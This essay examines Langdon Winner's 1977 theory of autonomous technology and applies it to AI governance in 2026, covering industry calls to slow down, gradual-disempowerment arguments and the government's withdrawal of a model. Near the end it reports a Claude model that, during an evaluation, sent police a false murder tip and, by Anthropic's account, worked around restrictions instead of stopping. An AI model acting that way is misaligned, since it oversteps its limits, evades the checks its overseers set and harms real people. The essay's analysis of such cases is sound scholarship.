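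The closure shows that an advisory office is vulnerable when the legislature it serves turns against it. It is weak evidence on whether assessment can steer technology, because the office could only advise, and Winner concedes that it was "never especially consequential". His explanation also differs from his 1977 theory, in which the party in power matters little. He now notes that similar organizations survived in several European countries, and suggests that stronger traditions of social democracy protected them. This suggests that political institutions affect how much scrutiny a technology receives, but it does not refute his theory, which describes large technical systems rather than advisory offices.

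By then Winner supported technology assessment enough to want the office restored, with a citizens' council, perhaps chosen by lot, in each of the 435 congressional districts. In a postscript of July 2021 he judged the prospects more remote than ever. Part of the work continues at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. *Returning Science and Technology Assessment to Congress*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that a bill to give the GAO's assessment team more explicit powers and its own funding failed.

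### Captives of other people

Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer who studied the American military economy, thought talk of autonomous technology protected the powerful. "Men may be captives, but only of other men," he wrote (p. 18). People who believe that a weapons system runs itself will not look for the officials who order the weapons, and so will do nothing to stop them. Winner admits that his approach is one-sided and that ideas of this kind have sometimes accompanied fascist philosophies (p. 18). His best answer to Melman comes much later, when he asks what happened in Soviet Russia after one set of masters was overthrown (pp. 265-277).

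The Bolsheviks shared some goals with any industrial state, such as growth, employment, consumer goods and a strong military. Winner calls a government that pursues these goals a "technological maintenance state". The Bolsheviks also had revolutionary goals. They wanted to end classes, give workers control of the economy and the state, and eventually create a society without a division of labor. Vladimir Lenin expected technical progress to serve both sets of goals. He wanted to electrify the country and adopt the "Taylor system", an American method of timing and standardizing each movement of a worker. In *State and Revolution*, written just before the revolution, he argued that capitalism had simplified administration until anyone who could read, write and do basic arithmetic could take part. He also expected the engineers who then obeyed the capitalists to obey the armed workers after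 the revolution (p. 271).

Winner replies that large technical systems usually need more specialists, more levels of authority and a wider gap between mental and manual work. Workers who took real control might also have preferred a less efficient factory. He judges that by the 1970s the Soviet Union had done remarkably well as a maintenance state but had "failed miserably" by the standards of its revolution (p. 272). Changing the owners had made little difference to the pattern of work. He accepts that personalities, factional conflict, war and economic crisis also shaped the outcome, and says it would be absurd to attribute it all to technology (p. 273).

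The Soviet example is a good reply to anyone who expects new owners to be enough. It is less convincing against Melman, because Lenin chose the Taylor system and praised it, and a single party suppressed those who wanted something else, so Soviet workers were captives of other people too. Winner also claims that a society's output is "about the same" whatever the motives of those in power (p. 264). But Soviet factories produced steel and weapons in quantity while shoppers faced shortages that were rare in Western countries with similar machinery. Technical requirements may explain why both had hierarchical factories, but not what the factories made or who got it.

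The political theorist George Kateb thought that stories of machines developing a will and enslaving their makers came from nothing more than a dislike of machinery, which he ranked among the "stalest and most pervasive emotions" of the age (pp. 17-18). Winner never believed that machines have wills. He treats the fear as a symptom and looks for the conditions that might produce it (p. 18). This is a fair answer to Kateb if those conditions can be described without the frightening language. Winner's ideas of drift and the technological imperative don't depend on that language, but his claims about what systems "need" and "demand" more often do.

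### Bridges and bicycles

Three years after the book, *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980) argued that technical things can embody specific forms of power and authority. It contained Winner's most famous illustration of technology as legislation, the story that Robert Moses, who built many of New York's roads and parks, made some two hundred overpasses on Long Island too low for buses in order to keep poor and Black people away from the beaches. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, called the story counterfactual. He traced it to Robert Caro's biography of Moses, which drew on an interview with one of Moses's engineers and on what a regional planner remembered almost half a century later. The 1977 book does not depend on this story, because it is mainly about effects that nobody planned. In *Scams Cannot be Busted*, a reply to critics, Joerges (1999) explained that he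 had not set out to prove Winner wrong about Moses. He doubted that any artifact has power in its material form, and looked for that power in the words of the people who speak for it. His doubt challenges the idea of technology as legislation, though Winner had already written in 1977 that physical equipment was not the most interesting part of the technological order (p. 331).

Social constructivists raised a related objection from the 1980s on. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker argued that the groups that care about an artifact, rather than any inner logic of technology, determine its form, and that these groups may see it quite differently. In their best-known example, athletic young men liked the high-wheeled bicycle for its speed and risk, while many women and older men considered it dangerous. Several designs competed before the low-wheeled bicycle with air-filled tires won general acceptance.

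Winner agreed with part of this. His 1980 essay had described attention to the social origins of technology as "a needed corrective" to naive determinism. In "Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty" (1993), however, he complained that constructivists studied how artifacts came about but largely ignored how those artifacts affected people. He argued that they followed the groups that had a say in the design and overlooked those with none. He also thought they missed patterns of change that run deeper than any group's immediate wishes, and avoided judging whether the results were good.

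Much of this quarrel is about timing. Winner had written in 1977 that the uses of a new invention are highly uncertain (pp. 92-93), and Pinch and Bijker studied that stage. The disagreement is about what happens once people rely on the invention. Winner held that using a technology at all "far outweighs" the matter of how one uses it (p. 320). Northern herders who bought snowmobiles fared differently from one another, which counts against this as a general rule. Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher of technology, later tried to keep what was useful on each side. His *Critical Constructivism* combines the study of particular designs, and the public controversies over them, with a broader criticism of technological civilization.

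### A theory without a test

Winner did not say what evidence would count against him; if he had, case studies could settle more of these disputes. He twice describes his ideas as testable. He suggests that one could find out how much of the federal budget or of consumer spending follows the ordinary order of ends and means, and how much reflects reverse adaptation, but this was not his "present purpose" (p. 252). He says his revised idea of technocracy would be difficult to measure precisely but "could certainly be tested" (p. 258).

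The budget test would be hard to carry out. To classify the money that Congress spent on the space shuttle, a researcher would have to decide whether the country wanted a shuttle or wanted to keep NASA's teams together, and the spending is consistent with both. Asking officials would not help much, since Winner expects people inside a system to adopt its goals sincerely. The researcher would need a record of what people wanted before the system existed, and even then they might have changed their minds for good reasons. Winner's hypothesis is about a trend and allows for exceptions (p. 251), so no single case could prove him wrong, and he gives no figures for measuring the trend.

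Winner's claim that officials of any class or ideology would take roughly the same steps (pp. 263-264) is easier to test, because a researcher can compare countries that depend on the same technology. France and Germany both depend on electricity and both built nuclear power stations, but France still gets most of its electricity from reactors, while Germany closed its last ones in 2023. If the imperative was to keep the reactors running, Germany did not follow it. If it was only to maintain the electricity supply, both countries followed it, but it left them free to decide whether to keep using nuclear power, one of the largest technical decisions a modern state can face.

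## From unintelligible systems to the governing of AI

A country deciding whether to keep a technology, as Germany did with its reactors, needs to know what the technology does for it and what could replace it. In his chapter on complexity (pp. 279-305), Winner asks how much people know about the systems that sustain them. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes held that people could be most certain about things they had made, because they had put them together and could take them apart (p. 279). Winner doubts that this applies to a modern society, whose systems millions of people have built piecemeal over many years.

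### More knowledge, less understanding

Winner measures ignorance by how much of the available knowledge a person or group does not understand, so ignorance grows when knowledge accumulates faster than anyone can learn it (pp. 282-283). The writer Arthur Koestler had described modern man as an "urban barbarian" who uses taps and switches but refuses to take an interest in how they work. Winner agrees that people do not understand the things they use, but he does not think they have refused to learn. He writes that nobody could learn more than a small part of what they would need to know (p. 283).

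Winner describes two kinds of complexity (pp. 284-285). *Manifest social complexity* is the mass of connections among specialists and organizations, which nobody can grasp as a whole. *Concealed electronic complexity* arises when computers take over work that people used to do face to face or on paper. People once handled each step of a bank transfer or a travel booking, but now the steps take place inside a machine.

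People can turn on a tap without understanding plumbing, but Winner argues that those who have only access to a system have no say in what it does or how it is designed (p. 287). Others expected new intellectual tools, including artificial intelligence, to restore the overall view, but in 1977 he had found none that could (pp. 287-288). Current AI models come much closer, because they can explain a statute or a sewage plant to anyone who asks. But their makers only partly understand them, so a person who uses them to make sense of other systems is relying on one more system that she cannot check.

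The political scientist Charles Lindblom thought society could manage without an overall view. Under his strategy of *disjointed incrementalism*, officials consider only policies that differ slightly from existing ones, and they need to know only what bears on the next step (p. 291). If one agency neglects something important, another is probably responsible for it, so every important interest has its "watchdog". Bargaining among the watchdogs then takes account of more values than a central planner could (p. 292).

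Winner asks why small adjustments by people who know and care little about the whole should add up to a good result. He compares Lindblom's answer to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and suggests that the troubles of modern cities are the work of a second, mischievous hand (p. 293). He also quotes Lindblom's condition that some kinds of change are safe only if they happen slowly. This is a good reply to Lindblom where technology changes quickly and the watchdogs notice late. But Winner does not say how fast is too fast, and his own chapter gives reasons to think that nobody could have the comprehensive view that Lindblom does without.

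### The Kaiser's order

One example in the chapter is a ruler who could start a system but not stop it. On August 1, 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm II declared a general mobilization, which set off the Schlieffen plan for a war on two fronts, beginning with an attack in the west. Each of the army's 40 corps needed 6,010 railway cars, and the timetable specified how many axles would cross a given bridge in a given time. Later that day, the Kaiser heard from his ambassador in London that Britain might keep France neutral, and he ordered the attack stopped. His chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told him this was impossible because the arrangements had taken a year to complete and, "once settled," could not be altered (pp. 299-300).

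Winner takes the story from the historian Barbara Tuchman and reports her evidence that the plan could have been halted. He adds that this did not help the Kaiser, who knew only how to set the plan going (p. 300). The Kaiser gave way because he could not check what his general, Moltke, told him, and Melman could reasonably have called him Moltke's captive. The case is therefore good evidence that a ruler can lose control through ignorance. But if the plan could have been halted, it is much weaker evidence that the system itself was beyond control.

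Winner also thinks large systems weaken responsibility. Adolf Eichmann, who organized the trains that carried Jews to the death camps, told his judges that he was a small cog. Lieutenant William Calley's lawyers argued much the same for him after the massacre at My Lai in Vietnam, while his superiors said they had not known what was happening. Both those nearest the killing and those furthest from it thus had excuses, and everyone was safe "except the victims" (p. 302). Winner calls such systems "vast webs of extenuating circumstances" (p. 303). Yet the courts convicted both Eichmann and Calley, so other people can still reject the excuses that a complex organization gives its members.

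Winner saw the same difficulty coming in computing. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, had responded to the argument that computers do only what their programmers tell them. He said that a programmer might set up an "evolutionary system" without understanding its limits, and would then not deserve full responsibility or credit for what it did. Winner pointed out that this would also excuse the programmer if the results were devastating. He asked what would stop an incomprehensible program from developing "a lethal edge", and answered, "Certainly not the programmer" (p. 304).

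Minsky's description fits today's large AI models well, since developers train them on data rather than writing out their behavior line by line. His conclusion about responsibility follows less easily, because the law often holds people liable for things they cannot fully predict, such as explosives or dangerous animals. A developer who does not know what a program will do has a reason to test it longer or keep it away from the public.

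### "If we don't do it, somebody else will"

Even a scientist who foresees the danger may think it useless to stop. The argument "If we don't do it, somebody else will" (p. 72) combines a prediction, that others would soon produce the same thing, with the conclusion that holding back changes nothing. For discoveries, there is good evidence for the prediction. The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber found that several people had often made the same invention independently. If Alexander Graham Bell or Elisha Gray had not produced the telephone in 1876, he thought, someone else would have done so within a year or two (pp. 66-67). Wiener went further, saying that if he held back, his work on cybernetics would fall to worse people. But Oppenheimer's explanation for changing his mind about the hydrogen bomb did not involve a rival. Once he saw how to build it, he felt that one had to "at least make the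 thing" (p. 73).

The prediction is less reliable for large and expensive projects. The historian G. Pascal Zachary discusses the Manhattan Project in *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026). In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and that Germany had stopped selling the metal. The warning led to the project, which set out to beat Germany to the bomb, but Germany never made a sustained effort to build one. Someone else would probably have discovered fission, as Heisenberg said, but that doesn't mean someone else would have built the bomb by 1945, which took a government's decision and enormous resources.

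Winner knew of only one case in which scientists had held back, the DNA moratorium of 1974 and 1975. It ended when the biologists decided that existing safeguards were adequate, although people at their meetings warned that high school students might soon be able to do the dangerous experiments (p. 72). But the biologists also agreed on stricter containment rules for riskier experiments, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued such rules for the research it funded. The short pause gave scientists time to agree on limits that remained in place after it ended.

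The political scientist Allan Dafoe explained more exactly when holding back is likely to fail. In "On Technological Determinism" (2015), he argued that determinists and their constructivist critics could both be right, depending on the scale they examine. A firm or a state may be free to turn down a useful technology for a while, but economic and military competition favors those that adopt it, which limits the ways of life that survive. The Kaldoaivi herders who could refuse the snowmobile only by giving up herding were in this position. Dafoe's mechanism fills a gap in Winner's account of drift, which explains how people arrive at results nobody chose but not why very different societies arrive at similar ones. Dotson (2015) cites both, Winner for the political implications of determinism and Dafoe for how people come to believe that a technology is unavoidable.

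### A slowdown in court

AI companies now make the argument from competition themselves. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if the company's global peers agreed and someone could enforce the agreement. Anthropic had filed to go public only days before. In July, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work, and asked the government to support a global effort.

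Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on September 12 urging the industry to slow down together. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, claiming that the rivals had made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of what customers paid for. The subscribers did not object to a company slowing down on its own. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also did not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

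The dispute supports Dafoe's account in one respect, because the plaintiffs would allow each company to do alone what the July signatories said competition discouraged. But it also shows that the law is partly responsible for this competition. Antitrust rules forbid many agreements among rivals, and a government can change those rules or impose the same limits on everyone. Amodei had asked Washington to mediate the companies' talks "or at least enable" them. There is good reason to be suspicious of such agreements, since companies that agree to do less can also use the agreement to protect their profits. Still, "somebody else will" is a much weaker excuse for a government that could restrain all the American companies at once, even though it would have to deal with foreign ones.

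### Systems that no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) build a more alarming argument on competition. Their argument resembles Winner's, though they cite Dafoe and not Winner. They argue that economies and states serve human interests fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because both depend on human work. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has to keep them reasonably content. If AI does the work more cheaply, companies and states that keep people in charge will fall behind those that do not, and both kinds of human influence will weaken.

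"Gradual Disempowerment" compares a state that no longer depends on its citizens' labor and taxes to one that lives on oil revenue and can ignore its people. The paper argues that economic and political problems would reinforce one another. A government might tax AI companies and distribute the money, for example, but citizens would then depend on a state that didn't depend on them. Society can drift away from human interests even while every AI system follows the goals it was given, which is close to Winner's idea of drift.

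In what Winner calls reverse adaptation, people remain part of the system and come to want what it can supply. *Gradual Disempowerment* instead describes a system that can do without people, so what they want matters less. The paper proposes human oversight of important decisions and taxes on AI revenue, but expects limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which examines their scenario and a similar one, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption is a serious weakness if governments can interrupt the progress. The argument also requires AI to replace people across most kinds of work, including governing. Winner's theory requires much less, because people can lose their say over a system that still employs them.

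### Two meanings of "autonomous"

Winner has taken little part in these debates. Zachary, who wants scholars to return to Winner's work, notes his "extended retreat from published debates" about technological change. He cites an essay, some 25 years old, in which Winner wrote that most people believed they "must scramble to catch up" with technology, while the academic theories of the day had little to offer on current decisions. Zachary finds the same belief in a 2025 video in which Senator Bernie Sanders describes AI as a force acting on society from outside. In *On Bullshit Engines' Politics*, a chapter for a volume on Winner's legacy, Williams (2026) asks what AI systems do and how they do it.

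Applying Winner to AI can easily cause confusion, because engineers call a program autonomous when it carries out a task without a person directing each step. Winner was writing about whether people still govern the course of technology as a whole, and he expressly denied that "the car literally drives itself" (pp. 227-228). Some cars now do, but a city that strictly controlled where they went would not have autonomous technology in Winner's sense. It would have it if ordinary cars, each with an attentive driver, took over its streets without anyone having decided that they should.

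In a small incident in 2026, an AI model acting alone sent police a false tip about a murder. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, reports that on July 18 Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks and perform them on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled out the form, indicating that it might have information about a killing. Anthropic notified the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police said that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families", as reported in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

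No person decided to send that tip. In Winner's examples, someone always carried out the final act and could have refused. He thought this mattered because he saw individual conscience as a restraint on what large systems do (p. 303). Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about officials and soldiers, who can question or disobey an order. When software takes the last step, that restraint disappears unless the developer has built in a replacement.

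Responsibility is nevertheless easier to trace here than in the Pentagon of Winner's day. Anthropic chose the test, the model and the live web pages. In a report that October, it disclosed that Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping in most of the incidents it had found. It also suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Software that gets around its limits is closer to the runaway machine of fiction than any form of autonomous technology Winner was willing to defend. But Anthropic could still cut off the model's access, so Claude was autonomous only in the engineers' sense, not in Winner's.

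### A model withdrawn

The US government showed in June 2026 that it could stop an AI product quickly. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a chaotic federal ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic was then worth $965 billion, according to Bloomberg. The fact that such a large company had to comply challenges the view that large technical systems always prevail over the state.

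The episode is a weaker example of governability, which also requires public institutions to set a technology's direction and pace and to enforce limits on it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary. The government had no formal testing process and no agreed threshold for danger, and it used export law for a purpose that law was not designed to serve. Because the models were already in use, the withdrawal also disrupted customers everywhere. Winner's technological imperative would lead one to expect this disruption, and a withdrawal will be more disruptive once more people rely on such models.

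An executive order that month called for a "voluntary framework" for government review of advanced models. Just Security noted that the order disclaimed mandatory licensing, which the president could not lawfully have created without authority from Congress. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The administration reportedly completed it in August but did not publish it, so outsiders do not know which models it covers, as Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions*. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, reports that Protect Democracy is suing to enforce its request for information about the framework. Winner wanted the people who live with a technology to take part in planning it, but the public cannot read the rules in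 this framework.

Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework also leaves out open models and relies on developers' cooperation, which makes it a poor tool for dealing with Chinese ones. Developers of open models publish the *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that others can run it themselves. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) warns that developers lose control once the weights are published, though he thinks export controls can still work if governments apply them in the right places. A government that wants to limit such a model therefore has to act before its release. Anthropic could withdraw its models in June, but nobody can recall published weights, so open models are an extreme case of the late politics Winner complained about.

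The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more confident that society will have time to respond. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they compare AI to electricity and argue that it can spread only as fast as people, organizations and institutions change. They want governments to focus on making society more resilient. Winner would agree that institutions matter, but even a slow change can be one that nobody chose, as when schools spent years adjusting their teaching to standardized tests. Competition also affects how much time institutions have. A court can wait ten years to use AI without losing cases to a rival, whereas a software company that waits may lose its customers within months.
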